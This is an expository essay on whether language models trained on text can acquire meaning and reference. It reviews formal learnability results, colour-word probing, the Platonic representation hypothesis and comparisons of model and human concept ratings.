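Ordinary writing about colour is less symmetrical, because it mentions blood, lemons and traffic lights and uses some colour words more than others. Each colour word has its own pattern of connections, so swapping two of the words would make many true sentences false. Anyone who had these patterns and a separate record of the colours could match the words to the colours. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises an argument of this kind by the philosopher Anders Søgaard. He thinks reference is probably learnable from raw text, because higher-order patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages and across different kinds of data, such as words and images.

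To match the relations among colour words to the relations among colours as people see them, a learner needs both, and a text-only learner has only the first. It could learn from text exactly how "red" relates to every other word and still have no seen colour to match it with. How closely real models' colour words follow human colour vision is a separate question, which researchers have answered by measurement.

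### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller similarly argued that a learner that reads all the Java code published on GitHub, but never runs any of it, can't learn what the code does. They acknowledged that unit tests might be an exception, because they include lines asserting that a piece of code gives a certain result. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, so these lines are clues to what the code does.

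Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such clues could take a perfect learner with unlimited data. Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, for example whether "2+2" equals "4". After a finite number of questions about an expression, it has to write down a representation of it. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, then has to decide from two representations whether the expressions are equal. The learner has emulated the language's meaning if, for every context κ and all expressions e and e′ that can occur there,

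value of e in κ = value of e′ in κ   exactly when   δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = 1

where μ is the learner and δ is the second program.

They proved that this is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals its expression, until it finds one that does. It writes down that string's position in the order. In a language of sums, the searches for "2+6" and "5+3" both stop at "8", so the two expressions get the same number. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

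Most languages are not strongly transparent. The variable x can be 2 in one part of a program and 7 in another, and the meaning of an English pronoun also depends on where it appears. Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of very simple languages in which this makes the learner fail. Each language has a secret number M, which may be infinite. Every program in the language contains a number n and defines a function that returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to represent this function so that the second program can tell, for any n, whether the function returns True.

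Suppose M is infinite. The learner asks about values of n up to 1,000, gets the answer "equal" every time, and outputs its representation. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have got the same answers and output the same representation. But when n is 1,001, the function returns True in the language where M is infinite and False in the one where M is 1,001, so one representation can't be right for both. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises at a larger number.

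This is a real impossibility result, but it is not clear that it has much to do with grounding. A learner that could run the programs would see True or False for one value of n at a time, which is what the oracle provides, and would get stuck in the same way. Knowing M would help, but a written sentence could state it. The result also depends on requiring the learner to answer perfectly for infinitely many values of n. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can halve the range with each question and needs only about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

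Even where the positive result holds, a learner that represents "8" by its position in a list can identify which expressions are equal but doesn't connect "8" to any group of eight things. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the link between words and objects, an ungrounded system lacks it by definition. They asked whether such a system could still behave as if it had that link.

### Networks that learned logic from equations

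In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested real networks on a strongly transparent language of logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". The training text consisted of equations between formulas with the same value. No equation had a bare "true" or "false" on one side, so the networks never saw a formula's value directly. They then trained a probe to tell from a network's internal representations whether two new formulas had the same value.

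A GPT-style network reached 98.8% accuracy with a simple probe, while an untrained network stayed at chance (50%). The trained network reached this accuracy only when the training text that contained "a = b" also contained "b = a", "a = a" and "b = b". Without those three equations, accuracy was 50.5%. Adding only "b = a" did not help, while adding only the self-equations raised accuracy to 92.7%. The network and the objective stayed the same throughout, so this failure came from the data, even though a logician would consider the added equations too obvious to write down.

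Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that the rest of a formula could invert a symbol's value. The simple probe's accuracy on the GPT-style network fell to 79.9%. When they had the network evaluate formulas directly, without a probe, its accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 91.1%, though results varied a lot depending on how they asked.

A second network of nearly the same size learned from the same equations by filling in hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. It evaluated formulas correctly 95.4% of the time in the transparent language but performed at chance in the changed language. This comparison suggests that the training objective matters, but it doesn't isolate the objective's effect, because the two networks also differ in which tokens they can use.

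Wu and colleagues also found that the largest BERT and GPT-2 models, from 2018 and 2019, failed to represent a similar feature of English, which is that replacing a name with another name for the same person can make a true sentence false. For example, "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly" can be true while "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false. These models are too old to show what current ones can do.

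### Reading entailment off probabilities

Text also contains clues to meaning because people tend to say what they believe and to avoid repeating themselves. After "I have two cats", we don't expect "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but "One is orange" would be fine. To predict which sentence comes next, a model may therefore have to track what sentences imply.

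Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this into theorems about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Their simplest speaker picks at random among the sentences that are true. With p(xy) for the probability of a text that begins with sentence x and then sentence y, they proved that

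x entails y   exactly when   p(xy) = p(xx)

To see why, suppose John is equally likely to have one, two or three cats, and a speaker can say "John has a cat", "John has at least two cats" or "John has three cats". The speaker picks two true sentences at random, possibly the same one twice. The chance of hearing "at least two" twice is 12.0%. The chance of "at least two" and then "a cat" is also 12.0%, because "a cat" is true whenever "at least two" is. The chance of "at least two" and then "three" is only 3.7%, because when John has two cats, the speaker can repeat "at least two" but can't truthfully say "three".

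Real people don't pick true sentences at random, so the researchers also considered speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. They called these speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Writing $ for the end of the text, the rule becomes

x entails y   exactly when   p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

In words, x entails y if y is as pointless after x as it would be after itself.

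An ideal model knows these probabilities exactly, but a real model has to estimate them from data. Merrill and colleagues calculated that estimating them by counting would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly GPT-3's training set. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as much data. A neural network might do better than counting, but the rule depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. This is so rare that getting its probability wrong hardly affects the next-token loss. So the data may contain the information, but the training objective gives a model very little incentive to learn p(yy) accurately.

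Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on real language models, including Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance, and models that predicted text better were generally more accurate. But the rule's direction was reversed on these collections, where entailed sentences tended to be more likely than the theory predicts.

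The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. The researchers estimated that Gricean speakers would produce such sentences at most about 0.005% of the time. Some of the sentences in the samples repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and added that it was "Not an orange- a lemon". Others drew conclusions or summarized. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models' own errors caused the reversal. The original rule also worked better for sentences with "and" and "or".

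So text carries information about entailment, and ordinary next-token prediction picks up some of it. A more general theorem from 2022, which doesn't depend on Gricean speakers, shows that any relation of meaning between sentences can be recovered from ideal probabilities, provided that each difference in meaning changes the probability of at least one text. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing this, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

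None of this determines what the words refer to. "It is red" entails "It is coloured" under all twelve ways of matching words to colours, so a model could learn every entailment in the language without learning which colour "red" refers to.

### A ceiling on what one utterance reveals

The most recent result comes from *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, in which Cheng and Cotterell (2026) asked how often any listener could recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. For example, if a builder shouts "Slab!", the word stands for a slab, but the builder means that someone should bring one.

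They use three variables. M is the meaning that the speaker intends, and U is the utterance. C is the context, which covers everything else the speaker and the listener share, such as who they are, what they can see and what they have said so far. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains on average for someone who knows only the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

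The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the context is known. The second is the uncertainty that the context removes for someone who already has the utterance. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first part is usually small, since people mostly understand each other.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are K possible meanings, and a program guesses the meaning from the utterance and is wrong with probability e. A friend who knows the right answer now has to tell us what it is. The friend first says whether the guess was right, which takes h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits on average. If it was wrong, the friend also has to pick out one of the other K − 1 meanings, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together these messages remove all the remaining uncertainty. The guess came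 from the utterance, so it can't tell us more than the utterance does, and therefore

H(M|U) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

or, writing a = 1 − e for the accuracy and using the fact that h(a) = h(e),

a ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − h(a)) / log₂(K − 1)

If there are five possible meanings and 1.5 bits of remaining uncertainty, log₂(K − 1) is 2, and the smallest e that satisfies the first inequality is about 0.31. So no learner can be right more than about 69% of the time, whatever its network or amount of training. The best possible accuracy may be lower. For example, if one meaning has probability 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each, the uncertainty is also 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

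Cheng and Cotterell checked the limit on artificial languages and then on two sets of human data. The first set was about 905,000 short Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". Each subtitle had one of 12 pronouns, either stated or implied, and in 20.3% of the subtitles it was implied. The task was to name the pronoun from the subtitle alone. The calculated ceiling was about 0.93. A simple baseline that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85, and none of six models with 2 to 14 billion weights did much better.

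Most of that 0.85 comes from subtitles that contain the pronoun. Where the pronoun is missing, the baseline is right only about a quarter of the time. The ceiling of 0.93 also seems to be based only on which pronoun, if any, each subtitle contains. The rest of the sentence can provide clues too, so 0.93 is not a firm limit for a model that reads the whole subtitle. The models barely beat the baseline, which is better evidence than the ceiling that the other words provide little information about the missing pronoun, at least for models of this size.

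In the second test, people played a game with three colour chips. One player described a target chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the other had to click on it. The models saw only the description and had to estimate the colour. With a tolerance of 0.2, in a colour space where each dimension runs from 0 to 1, the calculated ceiling was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

The ceiling of 0.70 is less secure than Fano's inequality itself. Cheng and Cotterell divide the continuous range of colours into cells around reference points, and assume that a guess within the tolerance always falls in the same cell as the true value. This can fail near a border. Suppose the reference points lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the tolerance is 1. A guess of 1.5 is close enough to a true value of 0.9, but the guess is in the cell around 2 and the true value is in the cell around 0. The calculation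 therefore counts some acceptable guesses as errors, so the true ceiling could be higher than 0.70.

### What restoring the context does to the ceiling

The colour game also shows how much the context helped. The second player had the same words as the models but could also see the three chips, and Cheng and Cotterell kept only the rounds in which that player clicked on the right one. "Darkish red" works well for picking one chip out of three, even though it describes an exact colour poorly.

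The formula gives the same result. In the example with five meanings, if the context reduces the uncertainty from 1.5 bits to 0.1, the ceiling rises from 69% to 99% with no change to the listener and no retraining of the model.

The limit applies to people too. A native Mandarin speaker who sees one subtitle on a blank screen can't know who is supposed to have the chewing gum, even after a lifetime of seeing and touching things. Three of the six models had trained on images, but this didn't help them much because they had no images from the television programmes.

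Much of the missing context is itself text. C includes the earlier conversation, and a subtitle file contains the lines before the one in question. We can divide C into a written part T, such as those earlier lines, and the rest, X:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;X|U,T)

A language model that reads the whole file gets the first part but not the second, and the second part shrinks whenever somebody writes down what is going on. A training corpus also consists mostly of connected documents, where later sentences often clarify earlier ones. The paper's title refers to learning language from textual corpora, but the theorem is about decoding one utterance at a time.

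Cheng and Cotterell point out that a system can't learn what it can't represent. That is true of what a particular utterance means without its context, but learning a concept is different. Someone with normal colour vision and perfect English has the concept of red, but also can't tell from the word alone which shade a speaker means.

They also see their result and the 2021 theorem as evidence that the same thing is missing, grounding outside language. Neither result shows this, because the 2021 theorem would still hold for a learner that could run the programs, and the new limit would still hold for a fluent person. The new limit supports the view that language models lack context at least as well as it supports the view that text can't teach meaning.

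### Does meaning require a link to the world?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think the grounding problem assumes the wrong idea of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (whose argument Xie and Alanwar also summarise) start from conceptual-role semantics, the view that a mental state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. If that is right, a model that learns these relations from text has captured important aspects of meaning, even before anyone connects its words to things.

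The colour circle is an awkward case for this view because all six words in that small language have the same role, so their roles alone can't make them mean different things. A defender can correctly reply that real colour words have different roles, but there still seems to be a difference between knowing everything people say about red and knowing which things are red.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a link to the world is necessary, but deny that it requires a body or a camera. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including sensorimotor grounding, which comes from perceiving and acting, and referential grounding, the relation by which an internal state picks out something in the world. They argue that Harnad's problem is about referential grounding. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it has the right causal history, and a text-only model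 can have such a history, particularly after training on people's judgements of its answers. A model trained on images might still lack it. They claim only that a text-only model's internal states can be about the world, not that the model understands anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the history of a model's training text, which comes from a community of speakers, may be enough for the model's words to refer to things. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's example was a person who can't tell an elm from a beech but still refers to elms by saying "elm", because the word belongs to a community in which some people can tell them apart. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names, in which someone names a thing and a chain of speakers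 passes the name on.

If they are right, the colour circle argument is somewhat weaker. The English word "red" refers to red, so a model that uses the English word may refer to red even if its training text would fit other colours equally well. But a speaker can refer to something without being able to recognise it. Putnam's speaker refers to elms and still can't find one in a park. A model might likewise inherit the reference of "red" from its community without being any better at identifying a red mug, so knowing that it has inherited this reference doesn't help us much in predicting which tasks it will fail.

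Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied in June 2026 with an article subtitled "An internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern & Linzen". Internalists look for a word's meaning in the speaker's mind instead of the word's history. An internalist can accept that the training text came from people who were talking about the world, and still ask what inside the model functions as a concept does in a person.

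These disputes are partly about which standard to apply. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose that anyone who claims a system is grounded should first declare a standard, such as reference to objects, correct inference or proper use in social life. A system may meet one standard and fail another. The work on entailment is about inference, the work on the colour circle is about reference, and Cheng and Cotterell's work is about what a particular speaker had in mind on a particular occasion.

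### Testing for what words can't express

In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott explains why it is hard to find the missing meaning by asking text-only models questions that require it. These models take in and produce only text, so a researcher who wants to test one for an ability has to express that ability in words. But if words can express both the question and the right answer, a model could in principle have learned to give that answer from text.

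A perfect score on a written test would not show that a model had learned more than the words. Trott's extreme case is a system that stores the right response to every question in a table, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. On a written test, it would be indistinguishable from a system that solved the problems the way people do. Trott still recommends changing the questions to catch such shortcuts, and researchers can also look inside the network, as they did with Othello-GPT.

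If text leaves anything out altogether, it is most likely experiences that people struggle to describe. Trott mentions faces, mystical experiences and pain. How hard an experience is to describe depends partly on the language. English speakers agree much less about names for smells than about names for things they see, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as they name things they see. Doctors have also found that the words patients choose for a pain, such as "throbbing" or "burning", carry some information about its cause.

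If a written question has a correct written answer, a text-only model's wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the necessary knowledge can't be learned from text. Any of the other causes of narrowness could produce the same mistake.

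## Which human concepts do text-trained models acquire?

Text may contain enough information to work out how "red" relates to "orange", but a particular model trained on it may not learn this. To find out what models learn, researchers compare them with people, mostly in three ways.

Researchers can ask people and models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly the word "justice" relates to emotion, then to colour, and so on for hundreds of words. The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Ratings show whether a model can judge a word on a dimension named in the question, but not whether it would bring up that dimension unprompted.

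Free listing tests which human concepts a model has acquired. Researchers give a person or model only a word, such as "justice", and ask for the first few properties or situations that come to mind. Coders then sort the answers into categories such as emotion or social life. But people's lists depend on how they interpret the question as well as on what they know, and the same may be true of models.

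Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations instead of its answers. They can use a probe, or check whether words the model represents similarly refer to things that people find similar. These methods work even for models that can't follow instructions but, as with the Othello-GPT probes, a model may not use the information researchers find.

### How colour words are arranged

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured how much networks trained on ordinary writing had learned about which colours people see as similar.

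The human data came from a collection in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distance matches how different two colours look. The position of the word "purple" is the average position of all the chips that people called purple. The model data were the internal vectors for 18 common colour words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These text-only networks had learned by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones, so the results don't directly concern next-token prediction.

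The first comparison tested whether, among all 153 pairs of the 18 words, the pairs most alike in colour were also most alike in the network. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. With the words placed in sentences, the best layer of BERT scored about 0.25. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation, so the method alone did not produce it. When all versions of BERT were given the same sentences, the correlation rose from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest. But a simple count of which words occur near each colour word reached 0.17.

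The second comparison used a linear map trained to predict positions in colour space from a network's vectors. With BERT's vectors, this procedure explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did with shuffled colours. With the simple word counts, the figure was 72. So the networks had learned something about how colours are arranged, but most of the information the map could use was available from basic word statistics.

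Neither comparison shows that a network has learned which colour "red" refers to. The first uses only similarities between pairs, and these don't tie any word to its colour, as with the colour circle in the previous section. The second links words to colours, but the researchers supply that link when they train the map.

The match with human vision was worse for colour words that often appear in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better for words that describe many different things. Colour words that occurred more often in plain statements such as "The banana is yellow" did not match human vision any better, although one might expect such statements to help most.

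### Learning a whole domain from a few examples

If a model knows how the words in a domain are related, a few examples should be enough to connect all of them to things outside the text. For example, someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this on GPT-3 and four versions of its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*.

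The direction task used text grids of zeros with a single 1, and the right answer was the word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast". Each prompt gave examples for some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and ended with a question about a direction it had not shown, such as southwest. The colour task was similar, with each colour written as three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt gave the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, and ended with a question about a colour outside that region.

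Tables of colour codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds, so that "north" might mean east, with every other direction shifted by the same angle. A model could still answer correctly there by using the relations between the words, but not by relying on memory. In a third kind of world, they assigned the words at random, which made the relations useless too.

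| Words not shown in the prompt | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the domain's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (left, top, …) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | below 1% |

GPT-3's first answers were about as accurate in the rotated worlds as in the true one. This is good evidence that it had learned relations from text and could apply them to a new world. The GPT-2 models scored close to chance on positions and directions, so the ability appeared between 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters.

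GPT-3 was still wrong at least 70% of the time, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". Many of its mistakes were near misses, such as "wine" for dark red. Patel and Pavlick could also test only domains that could be written as text. A grid with one marked cell is much simpler than a photograph, and we can't learn from this method whether a model could connect its words to what a camera records.

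### Do text and image models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that as neural networks get larger and train on more data and tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper compares text and images to different shadows of the same world.

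Their mathematical argument starts with an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. They consider networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the best solution is to make the similarity between two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

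PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 2 bits. Replacing each event with its picture or description doesn't change how often things occur together. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions should therefore learn the same similarities.

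This argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect the shared information to limit agreement in such cases. The proof also concerns networks trained to recognise pairs, so it doesn't directly cover next-token prediction.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real networks using Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model rated most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model rated most similar to the image's own caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten images. The score was the average fraction that matched. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher,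 but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. When a network describes each item with more numbers, many measures of similarity go up even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Two 30-layer networks, for example, have 900 pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which image and measuring how high the score went by chance. After this correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare all the items at once,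 but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned how close those neighbours were. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so it is nearest for both models. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't rule out agreement.

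The score stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. Text and image models therefore agree about broad groupings, such as which items are cars, but not about which cars are most alike. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with the vision model rises with language ability and then levels off. Recent models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge don't agree with it more.

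Their other measurements suggest that the split between broad and fine structure is less sharp. They gave ImageNet photographs captions of up to 500 words and checked whether text and image models ranked pairs of photographs similarly. Agreement was only 51–58% of what two vision models achieve with each other over all pairs, but 77–85% for pairs within the same class of object. So the models share some fine detail when the captions include it. But agreement stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, so the remaining difference doesn't seem to come just from what the captions leave out.

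In the most recent test, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separate which items are related from how far apart they are, two questions that earlier measures had mixed together. To compare relations across a whole collection, they connected all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that both trees shared. After correction for chance, larger models agreed more about both these links and close neighbours. When the distances also had to match, the agreement was much weaker and the trend flattened. This distance requirement could be very strict. At the middle of three settings, a shared link counts for only 37% of its full value if the two distances differ by 1%.

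Text and image models show some convergence, mostly in which things belong together, but this doesn't establish that the convergence has anything to do with a shared reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that alignment across modalities is real and relevant to the grounding problem, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to what Huh and colleagues call reality, because that is a probability distribution over events and not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, measuring its responses won't settle whether it stands for horses or for horses-or-cows-at-night. Comparing which things two networks treat as similar can't settle this either.

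Even modest agreement could be useful in practice. Huh and colleagues suggest that it might give a language model some visual grounding without paired examples, because someone could match the two arrangements. Søgaard makes a similar argument about word patterns. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Schnaus and colleagues that matches images with words without training on pairs, but note that its tests covered small collections, such as sets with 100 categories.

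### Visual skills and colour knowledge without sight

Training on text can also prepare a network to handle images later. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models of 3 billion weights, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as computer code, mathematics, law or writing about food. They then gave every model the same image encoder and image training, so any systematic difference in how well the models handled images had to come from the text.

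The models differed considerably on tests of counting, spatial relations and depth. The best were trained on either text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or visual description, such as writing about art and food. A little visual description helped a lot, but the benefit soon levelled off, while adding more reasoning text kept helping. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the image encoder and image training.

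Reading code makes a model better at questions about pictures, even though code contains few descriptions of how things look. The models probably learned to reason about what the encoder supplied without needing visual concepts. Before the tests, each model also trained on a million captioned images and about two million further image tasks. The experiment therefore shows that text affects how well a model learns from images, but it doesn't show what a model could do with text alone. Huh and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained only on text wrote programs that draw pictures. Vision networks trained entirely on those pictures learned decent representations of images.

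People can also know about colour without having seen it. Abdou and colleagues cite recent experiments, including work by Judy Sein Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. Philosophers since at least John Locke have doubted that someone born blind could have coherent knowledge of colours. The participants must have learned this from what others say and from inference. For example, someone who knows that an animal hides from predators in snow can work out that it is probably white.

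Neither blind people nor text-only models can pick out a red mug by looking, but both still know a great deal about colour.

The comparison is imperfect, because blind people have touch, hearing and a body, and have handled many of the objects whose colours others describe. They also talk with sighted people who can correct them, and they learn from far fewer words than a language model does. Their knowledge shows that people can learn a lot about colour without sight, but not that text alone is enough. It also means we can't simply attribute a model's mistakes about colour to its lack of sight.

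Huh and colleagues mention William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. A 2011 study by Held and colleagues found that children who gained sight could not do this immediately but learned to quickly. If language models resemble these children, images should help them mainly by connecting concepts they already have, as the few examples in the prompt did for GPT-3.

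### What models say about justice

Comparing models' ratings of words with people's is a direct test of whether text leaves out sensory information. Xu, Peng and colleagues made this comparison in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The ratings agreed most on features that don't involve the senses, less on sensory features and least on motor features, which concern moving one's body. A supporter of the missing-grounding view would predict this order.

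*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a similar test of 21 newer models, which rated 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, five of them sensory. The best model's ratings, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people's at r = 0.76 on average. The paper estimates that ratings from two panels of people would correlate at about 0.89, but an appendix gives 0.78, which would leave almost no gap between the model and people.

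The researchers then used a free-listing task, in which the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, following the same instructions people had received in an earlier study. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor experience, emotion and internal states, social life, and verbal association. For each category, the researchers checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The best model's agreement with people averaged 0.37 across the categories, compared with an estimated 0.97 between panels of people.

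| Model | Accepts images | Listing | Ratings, all dimensions | Sensory ratings | Motor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
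| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The sensory ratings don't fit the idea that text lacks sensory information. Llama 3.1 accepts only text, yet its agreement with people on sensory dimensions rose from below zero in the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.73 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Agreement on motor ratings is still weak, as Xu and colleagues found, but missing information is a poor explanation here too, because the small Llama model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by a wide margin and is very unlikely to have read more about movement. The motor score comes from a single question about how much a word relates to self-motion, so it may partly reflect how each model interprets that question.

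In free listing, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties about emotions and internal states. Their answers were also much more similar to one another's than to people's. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the largest of the three Gemma models did worst of all 21. A second experiment with 236 abstract words and different categories gave a similar result. The best score was 0.36, compared with 0.91 between panels of people.

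The gap is real but smaller than it looks. The figures of 0.97 and 0.91 compare the averages of whole panels, which are much steadier than any one person's answers. The second experiment had about 30 people per word, so the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a panel's reliability to that of its members, implies that one person's answers would correlate with a panel's average at only about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is still lower, even though it is an average over ten runs, but it is much closer to 0.48 than to 0.91.

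The gap seems to extend to concrete concepts, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe it as specific to abstract ones. On the concrete nouns they used as a control, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, which is better than on abstract words but still far below the panels of people, who again agreed at above 0.9. The use of a model to sort the answers matters less. When the researchers sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average agreement changed by only 0.014.

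The gap isn't limited to text-only models. Most of the 21 models, including the leading commercial ones, accept images, and they show the gap too. The two models closest to people, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, are text-only. This doesn't prove that images are useless, since the models differ in many other ways.

Missing knowledge isn't a good explanation either. A model that can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion has the relevant information, even if it leaves it out when listing properties freely. Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs of this inside two Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many separate features, to look for features that tracked the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, including for sensory dimensions, where the smaller model's own ratings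 didn't track the human ones (r = −0.09). Choosing the best matches from many candidates somewhat inflates these correlations. But the features did affect the model's answers, since turning one up made the model list more properties of the matching kind.

If models have the knowledge but don't use it, the training objective becomes a more likely cause than the data. Chlapanis and colleagues think that learning to predict text naturally leads models to rely heavily on verbal associations. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. All 21 models had further training after text prediction, much of it aimed at producing answers that people find helpful. An assistant trained this way may respond to "justice" with something like a dictionary entry, while a volunteer in a psychology study thinks of a courtroom or of being treated unfairly. Giving the same task to base models and to their further-trained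 versions would show at which stage this reliance appears.

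## Does training on images change what a model can do with text?

The 21 models in the free-listing experiment differ in size, maker and training recipe, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of training on images. A better test uses matched pairs of networks, with only one in each pair trained on images, and asks both written questions with no picture attached. The questions leave out pictures because a network that has never received an image will fail a question about a photograph simply because it lacks an input. If the network trained on images does better on the written questions, the images (or whatever came with them) taught it something it can use on text alone.

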